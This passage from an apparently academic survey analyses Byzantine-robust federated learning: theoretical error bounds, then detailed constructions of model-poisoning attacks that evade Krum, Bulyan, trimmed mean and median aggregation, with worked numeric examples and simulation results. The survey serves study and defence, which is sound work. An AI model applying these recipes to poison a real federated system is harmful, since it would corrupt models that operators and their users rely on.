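average of ‖g_i − g‖² ≤ ζ² + B² · ‖g‖².

They added the B² term because no fixed ζ can bound the differences between honest gradients even in simple least-squares regression. In their counterexample, one of two honest devices has gradient w, and the other always has gradient 0 because its data contain no information about this parameter. The average squared difference from the mean gradient is w²/4, which grows without limit as w grows. But the squared mean gradient is also w²/4, so the combined condition holds with ζ = 0 and B = 1.

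For smooth, strongly convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that an algorithm can guarantee a bounded error only if

c/m < 1/(2 + B²).

Below this breakdown point, the guaranteed gap between the final loss and the best possible one cannot be smaller than

(1/8μ) · c/(m − (2 + B²)c) · ζ²,

where μ measures how strongly the loss curves. For B = 0 the breakdown point is the familiar one half. For B² = 2 it is one quarter. With 20 of 100 devices compromised, the fraction that multiplies ζ²/8μ is 0.33 for B² = 0, 1 for B² = 2 and 10 for B² = 2.9, and at B² = 3 no guarantee is possible.

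An extension of the least-squares example shows where this formula comes from. Suppose only a share p of the honest devices hold data on a parameter and their data all fit the same value best, while the other honest devices have gradient 0. Then B² = (1 − p)/p, and the condition c/m < 1/(2 + B²) simplifies to c < p(m − c). In other words, there must be fewer compromised devices than honest devices with relevant data. If 10 of 100 devices are compromised and only 9 of the 90 honest ones hold data on a parameter, the attacker can choose its value, because the compromised devices outnumber those 9 and the other 81 honest devices make no difference.

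Allouah and colleagues' proof has the same structure. In their hardest case, c devices pull the model towards one target, c others pull it towards another, and the remaining m − 2c have almost flat losses. Either group of c devices could be the compromised one, and at the breakdown point the two targets can be arbitrarily far apart.

In an experiment on MNIST, they gave each of ten honest devices images of a single digit and added between one and nine compromised devices, which reversed the signs of their gradients. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all failed to converge once compromised devices made up more than a quarter of the total, even with nearest-neighbour mixing, a repair that averages similar updates first. A limit of one quarter would fit B² = 2. But the experiment used only one rather simple attack, and a better one might succeed with fewer devices. It also doesn't show that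 every rule would fail at that point.

Allouah and colleagues also prove an upper bound. Without sampling noise, gradient descent using a rule with coefficient κ brings the average squared gradient down to κζ²/(1 − κB²) if κB² < 1. A rule with κ = c/(m − 2c), the floor in the table, would match both the breakdown point and the order of the lower bound. They know of no rule that reaches this floor, so the guarantees for existing rules stop holding at a smaller share of compromised devices. In a least-squares experiment with 20 honest devices, a version of the upper bound tracked the measured error fairly well while few devices were compromised. When more than a quarter of the devices were compromised, the bound was too loose to be a useful prediction, exceeding even the loss of the untrained model.

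### Tighter bounds for a given κ

Karimireddy and colleagues' lower bound assumes the server uses the best possible rule, so it may greatly understate the error of Krum or the median. Shi and colleagues instead assume that only a rule's κ is known, and show that the squared gradient can then remain at order κζ², which for Krum is about ζ² even if only one device in a hundred is compromised. Ruan and colleagues extend this to the combined condition and obtain κζ²/(1 − κB²), the same order as the upper bound. Without momentum, sampling noise adds a further error of order κσ²/(1 − κB²). Momentum removes this further error over a long run, but not the error due to differences in data.

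Both papers prove these bounds by constructing an artificial rule whose errors are as large as its κ allows. The bounds therefore show that no better guarantee can be derived from κ alone, but they do not show that Krum or the trimmed mean must perform this badly. Proving that either rule does better would require using properties of that rule beyond its κ.

Additional assumptions can also improve the guarantees. In *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) shorten long gradients before aggregation, using a threshold that adapts to the gradients received. They prove that this gives a smaller final error when training starts from a good model. The improvement is not guaranteed when training starts from random parameters.

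## Attack construction: how Krum and Bulyan come to select a crafted model

The lower bounds for a given κ rely on artificial rules, but an attacker has to find messages that exploit the rule a real server runs. Fang and colleagues treat finding these messages as an optimisation problem, which the attacker solves again in every round.

Let w be the global model that the devices receive, h the next global model if every device were honest, and a the next global model under attack. For each parameter j, the sign s_j is +1 if honest training would increase the parameter and −1 if it would decrease it. The attacker chooses the c crafted models to maximise the directed deviation,

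s_1 · (h_1 − a_1) + s_2 · (h_2 − a_2) + … + s_d · (h_d − a_d).

If a parameter would have increased without the attack, it adds to this sum when it ends up lower than it would have been. The signs give only the direction of each change, so a parameter that honest training would barely change counts as much as one it would change a lot. The deviation in one round may be small, but the attacker expects it to accumulate over many rounds.

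Fang and colleagues also tried a goal without signs, in which any movement away from h counts. It worked at least as well as the signed goal against Krum, but much less well against the trimmed mean and the median.

### The crafted model and its copies

With 20 compromised devices and a million parameters, the attacker would have to choose 20 million numbers, and Krum's output can jump when any of them changes slightly. Fang and colleagues make two simplifications. First, they consider only crafted models of the form

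a = w − λs, with λ > 0,

which move every parameter by the same amount λ in the wrong direction, starting from the global model the devices have just received. Starting from h instead made the attack less effective. Second, the other c − 1 compromised devices send nearly the same model. If Krum selects the crafted model, the directed deviation is a constant plus λd, so the attacker only has to find the largest λ at which Krum still selects it.

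The copies lower a crafted model's Krum score because they count as its neighbours. With m = 100 and c = 20, Krum counts 78 neighbours. For a crafted model, 19 of these are copies at almost no distance, so only the 59 honest neighbours add much to its score. An honest model has no such copies, so all 78 of its neighbours usually add something. At c = 48, the most that Krum tolerates in theory with 100 devices, 47 of a crafted model's 50 neighbours are copies and only three are honest.

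The attacker computes λ as if the copies were exact, then draws the other c − 1 models at random within a Euclidean distance of 0.01 of the first, because a server could easily detect exact duplicates. Sending near-copies requires the compromised devices to coordinate in every round, which Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, consider impractical across many phones. In their attack, each compromised device works alone and chooses the size of its perturbation based on the sequence of global models it has received.

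### An upper limit on λ

Fang and colleagues prove that λ can be at most

√( Q / ((m − 2c − 1) · d) ) + R/√d.

Here Q is the lowest score among the honest models when Krum counts only honest neighbours, and R is the largest distance between an honest model and the received global model w.

The proof starts from the fact that Krum selects the crafted model only if no honest model has a lower score. The copies add nothing to the crafted model's score, so the squared distances to its m − 2c − 1 nearest honest neighbours must add up to at most Q. (Crafted models can lower an honest model's score by becoming its neighbours, but they cannot raise it.) The crafted model differs from w by λ in each of d parameters, so it is √d · λ away from w, while every honest model is within R of w. By the triangle inequality, the crafted model is therefore at least √d · λ − R away from every honest model. If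 λ is large enough to make this positive, then

(m − 2c − 1) · (√d · λ − R)² ≤ Q,

and solving for λ gives the limit. If λ is smaller than that, the limit holds anyway.

Non-IID data tend to increase both terms. Q grows with the distances between honest models, and R grows when one device's data pull its model unusually far from w. Fang and colleagues therefore suggest that more diverse local models leave "more room for attacks".

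The theorem doesn't prove this because it gives only an upper limit. If all honest models were identical, Q would be zero, and R/√d would still be positive because honest training had moved them away from w. But no crafted model of this form could be selected, since each honest model would have a score of zero.

### The search for λ in the nine-device example

The attacker starts with λ at its upper limit and runs Krum on the crafted and honest models. If Krum selects an honest model, the attacker halves λ and tries again, until Krum selects the crafted one or λ falls below 0.00001.

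In the nine-device example, the six honest updates have a mean of 1.0, so s is +1 and a crafted update of this form equals −λ. Krum scores each update by its distances to its four nearest neighbours. For a crafted update, two of these neighbours are its copies and the other two are honest updates.

For the spread set (−0.6, 0.0, 0.8, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.6), Q is 4.2 and R is 2.6, so the limit on λ is 4.05. Krum rejects the crafted updates at −4.05, −2.02 and −1.01, then selects the one at −0.51. To simplify the scores, take three crafted updates at exactly −0.5. Their nearest honest neighbours are −0.6 and 0.0, at squared distances of 0.01 and 0.25, so each crafted update scores 0.26. The lowest-scoring honest update, −0.6, scores 0.39. Krum therefore returns −0.5, which moves the global model backwards, although the mean honest update would have moved it forwards by 1.0.

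For the tight set (0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2), the limit on λ is 1.37, but the search finds no value that works. Even a crafted update just below zero scores about 1.45, against 0.06 for an honest update of 1.0. The attacker can still slow training by dropping the requirement that the update point backwards. Three crafted updates at 0.82 each score 0.0068, because the honest updates 0.8 and 0.9 are close to them. The best honest update, 0.8, scores 0.0112, so Krum returns 0.82 and the step is 18% shorter than the honest mean.

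In both sets, Krum can select one of three identical crafted updates placed anywhere down to the lowest honest value, but no lower. That value is 0.8 in the tight set and −0.6 in the spread set, so how far the attack can move the model depends on the honest device whose update differs most from the others. The exact outcome also depends on the version of Krum. With the crafted updates at −0.5, the modified Krum, which counts one more neighbour, would return the honest update 0.0, and the model would stand still instead of moving backwards.

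Shejwalkar and Houmansadr criticise the search for stopping at the first λ that works. Because each step halves λ, the result can be little more than half the best value. In the spread set, the search stops at 0.51, close to the limit of 0.6. Their own search reduces the perturbation until it works, increases it until it fails, and continues to alternate in ever smaller steps. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) uses a similar bisection to attack Krum with backdoors, a kind of targeted attack.

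### With partial knowledge

An attacker who cannot see the honest models cannot compute s or check what Krum will select. In Fang and colleagues' partial-knowledge version, the attacker estimates the signs from the average of the c local models that the compromised devices would have sent if honest. If a parameter is larger in this average than in the received global model, the attacker assumes honest training would increase it.

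The attacker then looks for the largest λ at which Krum would select the crafted model from a pool of only this model and those c models. If no λ above the threshold works, the attacker adds a copy of the crafted model to the pool and searches again, repeating until one does.

The server may still reject a crafted model that was selected in this rehearsal. Non-IID data make the rehearsal less reliable, because the compromised devices' data may not resemble the other devices' data. If the only compromised device in the spread set held the data behind the update of −0.6, the attacker would estimate the wrong sign and try to push the model forwards. Uneven data therefore leave more room for a crafted model to be selected, but make it harder for an attacker with partial knowledge to find such a model.

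*Bypassing Krum* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) presents a backdoor attack that deals with the missing honest models in another way. The attacker trains several clean models on different parts of its own data, with varied training settings, and uses the distances to these models to predict Krum's score.

### Distances in many parameters

The one-parameter example understates what an attacker can do in a large model. Suppose every honest update is at distance S from the honest mean, and their directions from the mean are perpendicular to one another, as is roughly true of independent noise across many parameters. The squared distance between two honest updates is then 2S². A crafted update at distance r from the mean, in another perpendicular direction, has a squared distance of S² + r² from each honest update. If r is below S, the crafted update is closer to the honest updates than they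 are to one another.

With m = 100 and c = 20, the crafted update's score is 59 · (S² + r²). If r is above S, an honest update's nearest neighbours are all honest, so its score is 78 · 2S². The crafted update has the lowest score whenever r is below 1.28S, even if it is further from the honest mean than any honest update.

| Compromised devices (m = 100) | Neighbours counted | Copies among them | Honest neighbours needed | Greatest distance from the honest mean |
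|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 0 | 97 | 1.00S |
| 10 | 88 | 9 | 79 | 1.11S |
| 20 | 78 | 19 | 59 | 1.28S |
| 40 | 58 | 39 | 19 | 2.26S |
| 48 | 50 | 47 | 3 | 5.69S |

To reverse training, the crafted update must go past zero, so the honest mean must be shorter than the distance in the last column. Suppose honest training would change each parameter by 0.1 on average, and 20 of the 100 devices are compromised. If honest devices typically differ from the mean by 0.05 per parameter, no λ works. If they differ by 0.2, λ can be as high as 0.16, and if they differ by 0.4, it can reach 0.41. Doubling the spread more than doubles λ here because the first 0.1 of the distance only cancels the honest step.

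Reversal becomes easier late in training, when the honest mean is close to zero but differences in the devices' data keep S large. Real honest updates vary in their distance from the mean, and some point in related directions, so the exact factors in the table are unlikely to hold in practice.

### Transfer to Bulyan

Fang and colleagues attack Bulyan with the models they crafted for Krum instead of designing a separate attack. Bulyan's first stage uses Krum to select models. With m = 100 and c = 20, this stage keeps 60 models, and the second stage averages 20 of their values for each parameter.

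Suppose all 20 crafted models are among the 60, and that for some parameter their values are lower than those of the 40 honest models. The median of the 60 values falls between the 30th and 31st lowest, which are the 10th and 11th lowest honest values, so only a quarter of the honest values are below the median.

The second stage might now discard every crafted value and still give a distorted result, because it averages the values closest to a median that the crafted models have shifted. If the 40 honest values follow a bell curve, this median is 0.67 standard deviations below their mean. When the crafted values are too far away to be included, the average of the 20 values closest to the median is still about 0.53 standard deviations too low. Crafted values close enough to be included can pull the average down further.

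This doesn't contradict Bulyan's proof, which allows a small error in every parameter at once. Non-IID data increase the standard deviation and therefore the shift.

Getting all the crafted models through Bulyan's first stage is harder than getting Krum to select one. Each time Bulyan selects a crafted model, it removes that model from the pool, so the remaining ones each have one fewer copy, and the last has none. In the idealised case with many parameters, and if Krum adjusts its neighbour count to the shrinking pool, this lowers the greatest possible distance from 1.28S to 1.00S. An attacker who sets λ to the largest value Krum accepts may therefore get only some of the crafted models selected by Bulyan.

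Shejwalkar and Houmansadr allow for this in their attack on Bulyan by looking for the largest perturbation at which its selection step still picks all c crafted models. They argue that trimming then achieves little, because the crafted values are distributed much like the honest ones.

### Starting from the honest mean

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr write every crafted update in one general form,

u + γp,

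where u is the mean of the honest updates the attacker knows, p is a fixed direction and γ says how far to go. The attacker maximises the distance between u and the server's result. Against Krum, this means finding the largest γ at which Krum selects a crafted update, and all compromised devices send the same one.

This attack starts from u rather than from the received global model, so it can succeed even when a reversal is impossible. The crafted update of 0.82 in the tight set has this form, with p = −1 and γ = 0.18.

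The attacker can choose between three directions.

- The inverse unit vector, −u/‖u‖, points exactly opposite to the honest mean and mostly affects the parameters that honest training would change most.
- The inverse sign, −sign(u), changes all parameters by the same amount, as Fang and colleagues do.
- The inverse standard deviation changes each parameter in proportion to how much the honest devices disagree about it.

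The attack's success depends heavily on the choice of direction. Against Krum on MNIST, the inverse sign was effective, whereas the inverse unit vector slightly improved the model. To choose a direction in advance, the attacker can simulate a small federation using the compromised devices' own data. With 20 compromised devices, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr simulate 20 honest participants and 4 attacking ones, and try all three directions. The most damaging direction in the simulation was also the most damaging in the full system.

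### Min-Max and Min-Sum

An attacker who does not know the aggregation rule cannot test whether the server would select a crafted update. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr therefore propose two attacks that only require it to stay reasonably close to the honest ones. Both look for the largest γ that meets a distance constraint:

- for Min-Max, the crafted update's distance to any honest update must be no more than the greatest distance between two honest updates;
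- for Min-Sum, the sum of its squared distances to all honest updates must be no more than the largest such sum for any honest update.

A crafted update satisfies the Min-Sum constraint exactly when it is no further from the mean of the honest updates than the most distant honest update is. This is because the sum of squared distances from any point to the n honest updates equals n times the point's squared distance from their mean, plus a constant.

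A two-parameter model shows how the constraints compare with what Krum accepts. Suppose 80 honest devices all raise the second parameter by 1, but half of them lower the first parameter by 1 and half raise it by 1. Their mean change is (0, 1). The inverse unit vector is (0, −1), so the attacker leaves the first parameter at 0 and lowers the second. The table gives the lowest value of the second parameter that each constraint allows with 20 compromised devices.

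| Honest updates | Krum selects the crafted update | Min-Sum | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) and (1, 1) | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.73 |
| (−2, 1) and (2, 1) | −0.95 | −1.00 | −2.46 |

All 80 honest devices agree about the second parameter, but their disagreement about the first lets the attacker cancel almost all of the change in the second. If they disagree twice as much about the first, the attacker can almost exactly reverse that change. Krum uses only the total distance between updates, so a crafted update can offset a large distance on one parameter with a small distance on another where honest devices disagree.

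In this example, Min-Sum narrowly overshoots what Krum accepts, while Min-Max overshoots by a wide margin. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr likewise find Min-Sum more effective than Min-Max against Krum and Bulyan in most of their experiments, and attribute this to its tighter constraint. Against Multi-Krum, Min-Max usually does more damage. Fewer of its crafted updates are selected, but those that are selected are more extreme, and Multi-Krum includes them in its average.

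More spread among honest updates doesn't help every attack on Krum. In FEMNIST, a dataset in which each device holds one person's handwriting, honest updates differ so much that both constraints become very loose. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain that the crafted updates can then be so far from the honest ones that Krum easily discards them. An attacker who knows the honest updates and knows that the server uses Krum can avoid this by checking whether Krum would select the crafted update.

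### Inner product manipulation

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, use a simpler crafted gradient, the honest mean multiplied by a small negative number, −ε. They argue that limiting the distance between the server's result and the true gradient is not enough, because training makes progress only if the two point in roughly the same direction, so that their inner product is not negative. Late in training, when the true gradient is short, a small error can make the inner product negative.

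In the general form of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, inner product manipulation moves the honest mean along the inverse unit vector until it is slightly past zero. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* subtracts 1.1 times the honest mean from the honest mean, which leaves −0.1 times the mean, so ε is 0.1. With one parameter, the attack coincides with that of Fang and colleagues. In the spread set, an ε of 0.5 gives the update of −0.5 that Krum selected earlier. With many parameters, the two attacks differ because inner product manipulation changes each parameter in proportion to its honest mean instead of by a fixed λ.

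Xie and colleagues prove that the attack succeeds against Krum when m = 2c + 3, where c is the largest number of compromised devices that Krum allows for an odd m. In that case, c − 1 of a crafted gradient's c + 1 neighbours are copies of it, and only two are honest. The proof assumes that every honest gradient is within ‖v‖ of the honest mean v, and that any two honest gradients are at least ε‖v‖ apart.

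Under these assumptions, an honest gradient can be at most (2 + ε)‖v‖ from the crafted one, so the crafted gradient's score is at most 2(2 + ε)²‖v‖². An honest gradient is at least ε‖v‖ away from every other gradient, crafted or honest. Its score is therefore at least (m − c − 2)ε²‖v‖². The first score stays the same as devices are added, while the second keeps growing, so Krum selects the crafted gradient once

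m − c > 2(2 + ε)²/ε² + 2.

For ε = 0.5, this requires at least 103 devices, 50 of them compromised, and for ε = 0.1, at least 1,767 devices, 882 of them compromised. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 25 devices, 11 of them compromised, Krum failed for values of ε up to 1, although the theorem does not cover these cases.

Krum withstood the attack at ε = 10. Blanchard and colleagues had tested a similar attack, which sent a very long vector opposite to the true gradient, and Krum had rejected it. According to Xie and colleagues, Krum looked safe in that test because the vector was so long. An attacker who shortens the same vector can get Krum to select it. At ε = 1, the attack reverses the sign of the honest mean. *SpectralKrum* (2025) treats sign reversal as the most basic attack, but notes that it can destabilise Krum when non-IID data scatter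 the honest updates.

### Hiding in the densest group

All these attacks use the overall spread of honest updates to decide how far a crafted update can deviate. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, point out that the shape of the distribution matters too. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 100 devices, non-IID data and no attacker, and plotted the honest gradients from six randomly chosen rounds. Many of the gradients formed a dense group away from the overall mean. Krum favours dense groups, so even without an attacker it tends to select a gradient away from the mean.

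The STRIKE attack first looks for a group of honest gradients in the densest region of the distribution. In a skewed distribution, the median usually lies between the mean and the densest region, so the attacker takes the direction from the honest mean to the median and picks the m − 2c honest gradients that lie furthest along it. The attacker then places the crafted gradients inside this group, as far from the honest mean as possible. Their distance to any member must not exceed the greatest distance between two members, which is the Min-Max constraint applied to the group alone.

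With m = 100 devices, c = 20 of them compromised, the group has 60 honest gradients. The 20 crafted gradients bring it to 80, the number of honest devices the server expects. The other 20 honest gradients then look like the compromised ones, and a rule that discards outliers may remove them. Those 20 gradients may come from the devices with the most unusual data, whose contribution no other device can replace.

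An attacker using STRIKE needs to know the honest gradients, and the attack depends on their skew as well as their spread. In the spread set of the nine-device example, the mean and the median are both 1.0, so the attacker would have no direction to search in.

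## Attack construction: how trimmed mean and median are shifted

To mislead Krum, an attacker has to get the server to select a whole crafted model. Trimmed mean and median handle each parameter separately, so the attacker can work on one parameter at a time. For each parameter, the attacker chooses c numbers that push the result as far as possible in the wrong direction.

In Fang and colleagues' attack, the compromised devices all send values below the lowest honest value for a parameter that honest training would increase, and above the highest honest value for one that it would decrease.

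### How discarded values move the result

In the nine-device example, honest training would raise the parameter by 1.0, so the three compromised devices aim just below the lowest honest update. For the tight set they might send 0.79, and the server receives

0.79, 0.79, 0.79, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2.

With β = 3, the trimmed mean drops all three crafted values, as intended, but it also drops the three highest values, which are the honest 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The remaining values, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, average 0.9. The median, the fifth value, is also 0.9.

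For the spread set, the three compromised devices each send −0.61. The server drops these values along with the three largest, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.6, and averages −0.6, 0.0 and 0.8. The trimmed mean is about 0.07 and the median is 0.0, while the honest mean is 1.0. The attack removes nearly all of the spread set's step, compared with a tenth for the tight set.

In both cases, the crafted values take up all the discards at the low end, so every value discarded at the high end comes from an honest device. This shifts the average even though no crafted value enters it.

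Sending −53 would give the same results. Lowering one of the values never raises the trimmed mean or the median, so making all c values as low as possible is optimal for the attacker. Once they are below every honest value, lowering them further changes nothing if β is at least c. The attack therefore achieves the largest possible directed deviation in a single round, whereas the attack on Krum only approximates it.

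Fang and colleagues keep the crafted values fairly close to the honest ones to make them harder to detect. If the lowest honest value is positive, they draw the crafted values between half of it and the value itself. The width of this range depends on the size of the parameter, not on how much the honest values vary. Suppose 80 honest devices send values around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The lowest is typically about 0.476, so the crafted values lie between 0.238 and 0.476, on average 14 standard deviations from the honest mean. This distance doesn't affect the trimmed mean or the median, but a server that compared whole models would easily detect it.

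### The size of the shift with 100 devices

Suppose m = 100, c = 20 and β = 20, and the 80 honest values for a parameter follow a bell curve. Their standard deviation (SD) includes sampling noise and differences between the devices' data. If the crafted values are below all the honest ones, the shifts are as follows.

- The trimmed mean drops the 20 crafted values and the 20 highest honest ones, and averages the lowest 60 of the 80 honest values. These are the lowest three quarters of the bell curve, which end 0.674 SD above its centre. The height of the standard bell curve at that point is 0.318, and the average of everything below it is 0.318/0.75 = 0.42 SD below the honest mean.
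- The median lies between the 30th and 31st lowest honest values, 0.32 SD below the mean. This mirrors the earlier example in which 20 devices sent huge values.

The same steps give the shifts for other numbers of compromised devices.

| Compromised devices (m = 100, β = c) | Honest values in the trimmed mean | Shift of the trimmed mean | Shift of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Lowest 90 of 95 | 0.11 SD | 0.07 SD |
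| 10 | Lowest 80 of 90 | 0.21 SD | 0.14 SD |
| 20 | Lowest 60 of 80 | 0.42 SD | 0.32 SD |
| 30 | Lowest 40 of 70 | 0.69 SD | 0.57 SD |
| 40 | Lowest 20 of 60 | 1.09 SD | 0.97 SD |

A larger β weakens the attack slightly. With 20 compromised devices, raising β from 20 to 30 reduces the shift from 0.42 to 0.35 SD, and at the largest possible β the shift is close to the median's 0.32 SD. Fang and colleagues also found their attack weaker when the server trimmed more. This is more likely because a larger β also removes the lowest honest values, which brings the remaining ones closer to the middle, than because it trims more of the crafted values, as they suggested. At β = 20 the server already discards practically all of the crafted values.

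All these shifts are proportional to the SD of the honest devices' changes, so the attack reverses a parameter's direction when the honest mean change is small enough relative to that SD. With 20 of 100 devices compromised, the honest mean change must be below 0.42 SD for the attack to reverse the trimmed mean, and below 0.32 SD for the median.

The attacker makes the same shift in every parameter at once. In a model with a million parameters, a shift of 0.42 SD in each moves the global model a Euclidean distance of 420 SD. A typical honest model is about 1,000 SD from the honest mean, so the shifted global model is closer to that mean than most honest models are. But the attack moves every parameter against the direction of training, whereas an honest model deviates against it in only some parameters.

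The shift also recurs in every round, but its total effect is limited because the honest mean gradient grows as the model gets worse. If the loss is bowl-shaped, a parameter settles where the honest mean gradient is 0.42 SD, which is large enough to cancel the attack. Take the earlier loss ½(w − t)², where t is the value that best fits a device's data, and suppose t has a standard deviation of 5 across honest devices. Under the trimmed mean, w settles about 2.1 away from the value that is best on average, and further training doesn't bring it closer.

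When non-IID data do not follow a bell curve, the median can do much worse than the table suggests. Suppose 45 of the 80 honest devices would raise a parameter by 1 and the other 35 would lower it by 1, giving a mean of 0.125. If the attacker adds 20 crafted values below −1, the 55 low values form a majority and the median is −1, about 1.13 SD below the honest mean. The trimmed mean falls only to −0.17, because it still includes 25 values of +1.

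Shejwalkar and Houmansadr call Fang and colleagues' attack on these rules heuristic. Their own attack again has the form u + γp, and they choose the γ that moves the server's result furthest from the honest mean. When p is the inverse sign and γ is large, every crafted value lies beyond the honest range and the two attacks have the same effect. No γ can move a parameter further against its honest direction in one round. If their attack lowers accuracy more, as they report, the advantage must come from something else, such as a different p or effects that build up over many rounds.

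### With partial knowledge

An attacker who sees only the compromised devices' data has to estimate both the direction of honest training and the range of the honest values. Fang and colleagues estimate the direction as in their attack on Krum. For the range, they compute each parameter's mean and standard deviation across the c local models that the compromised devices would have sent if honest. If they expect the parameter to increase, they draw the crafted values from 3 to 4 standard deviations below the mean, and otherwise from the same distance above it.

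If honest values follow a bell curve, each has a 0.135% chance of being more than 3 SD below the mean. The chance that none of 80 honest values is that low is 0.99865^80, or about 90%. With a cutoff of 4 SD, that chance rises to 99.8%.

The estimate of the range doesn't have to be accurate. If the true spread were twice the estimate, crafted values meant to be 3 SD below the mean would be only 1.5 SD below it. Some honest values would then be lower than the crafted ones, but the trimmed mean would still shift by 0.38 SD instead of 0.42.

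Wrong guesses about the direction weaken the attack more, because they push a parameter the way honest training was already moving it. For a neural network trained on MNIST with the trimmed mean, Fang and colleagues guessed 72% of the directions correctly on average with 50 devices and 76% with 100. A fifth of the devices were compromised in both cases, so the attacker had twice as many models to average in the larger system. If all parameters shifted by the same amount, each wrong guess would cancel a correct one, and the attack would achieve 44% of the full-knowledge directed deviation with 50 devices and 52% with 100.

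The loss in accuracy may shrink less, since the attacker is most likely to guess wrong on parameters that honest training barely changes. The guessing rates also give a rough idea of how small the honest steps were. With 20 devices, the attacker's estimate of the mean has a standard error of about 0.22 SD. If all parameters were alike, a 76% success rate would correspond to a mean honest change of about 0.16 SD. A shift of 0.42 SD would more than reverse that change.

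### A Little Is Enough

The attack in *A Little Is Enough* keeps the crafted values inside the honest range. For each parameter, every compromised device sends

honest mean + z · SD,

or the honest mean minus z · SD, since the bell curve is symmetric. The attacker picks the largest z at which the crafted value can still be expected to become the median.

To control the median, the attacker needs a majority of the values, and c of them are already crafted. The attacker therefore needs another

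k = ⌊m/2 + 1⌋ − c

honest devices whose values are even further out, where the brackets mean rounding down. For m = 100 and c = 20, k is 51 − 20 = 31. The other 49 of the 80 honest devices should be on the near side of the crafted value. The point with 49/80 = 61.25% of a bell curve on one side is 0.29 SD from the mean, so z is 0.29.

*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula in this form, dividing by the number of honest devices. The first version of *A Little Is Enough* divides by the number of all devices instead, which gives 69/100 and a z of 0.50. Its worked example has 50 devices, 24 of them compromised. The attacker needs two honest devices, and 48/50 gives a z of 1.75. But on average only about one of the 26 honest devices would be more than 1.75 SD out on the chosen side. Dividing by 26 gives 24/26 and a z of 1.43.

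Researchers often choose z by hand instead of computing it. On MNIST, with 12 of 51 devices compromised, *A Little Is Enough* shifted the parameters by 1.5 SD, though even its own formula gives a z of only 0.60. It used 1 SD for its main comparison on CIFAR-10. *FedSECA* (2024) found the computed value ineffective in a cross-silo system, one with a moderate number of participants such as hospitals, and set z to about 1.

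The attack needs only the mean and standard deviation, which the attacker can estimate from the compromised devices if their data are representative. *A Little Is Enough* presents this as an advantage over attacks that need full knowledge. In a review published by NeurIPS (2019), a reviewer asks what share of the devices counts as representative and points out that the paper doesn't state what information the compromised devices had in its experiments. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, and later Mouri and colleagues, describe the attacker as observing all the honest updates.

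Uneven data make representative estimates harder to get and can also invalidate the assumption of a bell curve used to choose z. In the example with 45 honest devices at +1 and 35 at −1, a z of 0.29 puts the crafted values at −0.16, between the two groups. The median becomes −0.16, whereas crafted values below −1 would have moved it to −1.

The attack still depends on the honest devices differing, because its effect is a multiple of the SD and would be zero if their values were identical. The abstract of the published version gives high variance between honest gradients as the condition for the attack. Özfatura and colleagues note that crafted updates are easy to spot as outliers when honest updates agree, and that using momentum on the devices weakens known attacks by reducing the variance.

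### Comparing the two attacks

In the nine-device example, z is 0.43. For the spread set, the crafted values are then 0.53, which gives a median of 0.53 and a trimmed mean of 0.62. Fang and colleagues' attack gives much lower values, 0.0 and 0.07. For the tight set, the median is 0.94 and the trimmed mean is 0.96, while Fang and colleagues' attack gives 0.9 for both.

The table compares the attacks for 100 devices, 20 of them compromised, when the honest values follow a bell curve. The last column shows results for a variant of the trimmed mean that averages the m − 2c values nearest the median. *A Little Is Enough* used this variant in its experiments.

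| Position of the crafted values | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean, β = 20 | Mean of the 60 values nearest the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 SD below the honest mean | 0.06 SD | 0.29 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.26 SD |
| 1 SD below the honest mean | 0.20 SD | 0.32 SD | 0.31 SD | 0.51 SD |
| Just below the lowest honest value | 0.49 SD | 0.32 SD | 0.42 SD | 0.19 SD |

The attacks are almost equally strong against the median. The attacker uses the formula for z to place the crafted values near the point to which extreme values would push the median.

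Crafted values at 0.29 SD are not trimmed by the ordinary trimmed mean, but they shift it little. The server discards 20 honest values at each end, so the remaining 40 honest values are balanced around the honest mean. The 20 crafted values shift the average of 60 by 20 · 0.29/60 = 0.10 SD. Extreme values shift it about four times as much, even though the server discards all of them.

The variant in the last column reverses this order. Because it doesn't have to drop equal numbers of values from the two ends, extreme values cannot force the server to discard the 20 highest honest values, though they can move the median. Crafted values close to the median stay in the average. Tests of the "trimmed mean" can therefore rank the attacks differently because they use different versions of the rule.

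The attacks also differ in whether they work against other rules. A model shifted by z · SD in every parameter is z times as far from the honest mean as a typical honest model. In the idealised calculation for Krum with 20 of 100 devices compromised, the server selects a crafted model if it is at most 1.28 times as far from the mean as a typical honest model. Shifts of 0.29 or 1 SD are within this limit, but models just beyond the honest extremes, at about 2.4 times the typical distance, are not. An attacker who doesn't know the aggregation rule can therefore use *A Little Is Enough* against Krum as well. A single compromised device may be enough, because Krum returns only one model.

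Bulyan can be even more vulnerable than the median. Suppose its first stage keeps all 20 crafted models and 40 representative honest ones. Applying the formula to these 60 models gives k = 11 and z = 0.60, and the crafted value is again the median. Bulyan then averages the 20 values nearest the median. For a typical parameter, these are the 20 crafted values, so the server discards all 40 honest values and returns the crafted one.

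## Simulations: how much damage the attacks do

Researchers measure how many more inputs a model misclassifies after an attack by simulating the devices, the server and the attacker on their own computers and testing the trained model. An operator can't work out that number just from knowing that the attack shifts every parameter by 0.42 standard deviations (SD).

*A Little Is Enough* measured the effect of such shifts in isolation. All 51 simulated devices added the same number of standard deviations (SD) to every parameter in every round, and the server averaged what it received. On MNIST, the best accuracy during training fell from 96.1% to 89.0% with a shift of 0.5 SD and to 82.4% with 1 SD. On CIFAR-10, the same shifts reduced it from 59.6% to 28.4% and 20.9%. The paper attributes the smaller drop on MNIST to the task being easier, so that the devices' updates soon point in similar directions,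 which limits how much an attacker can change.

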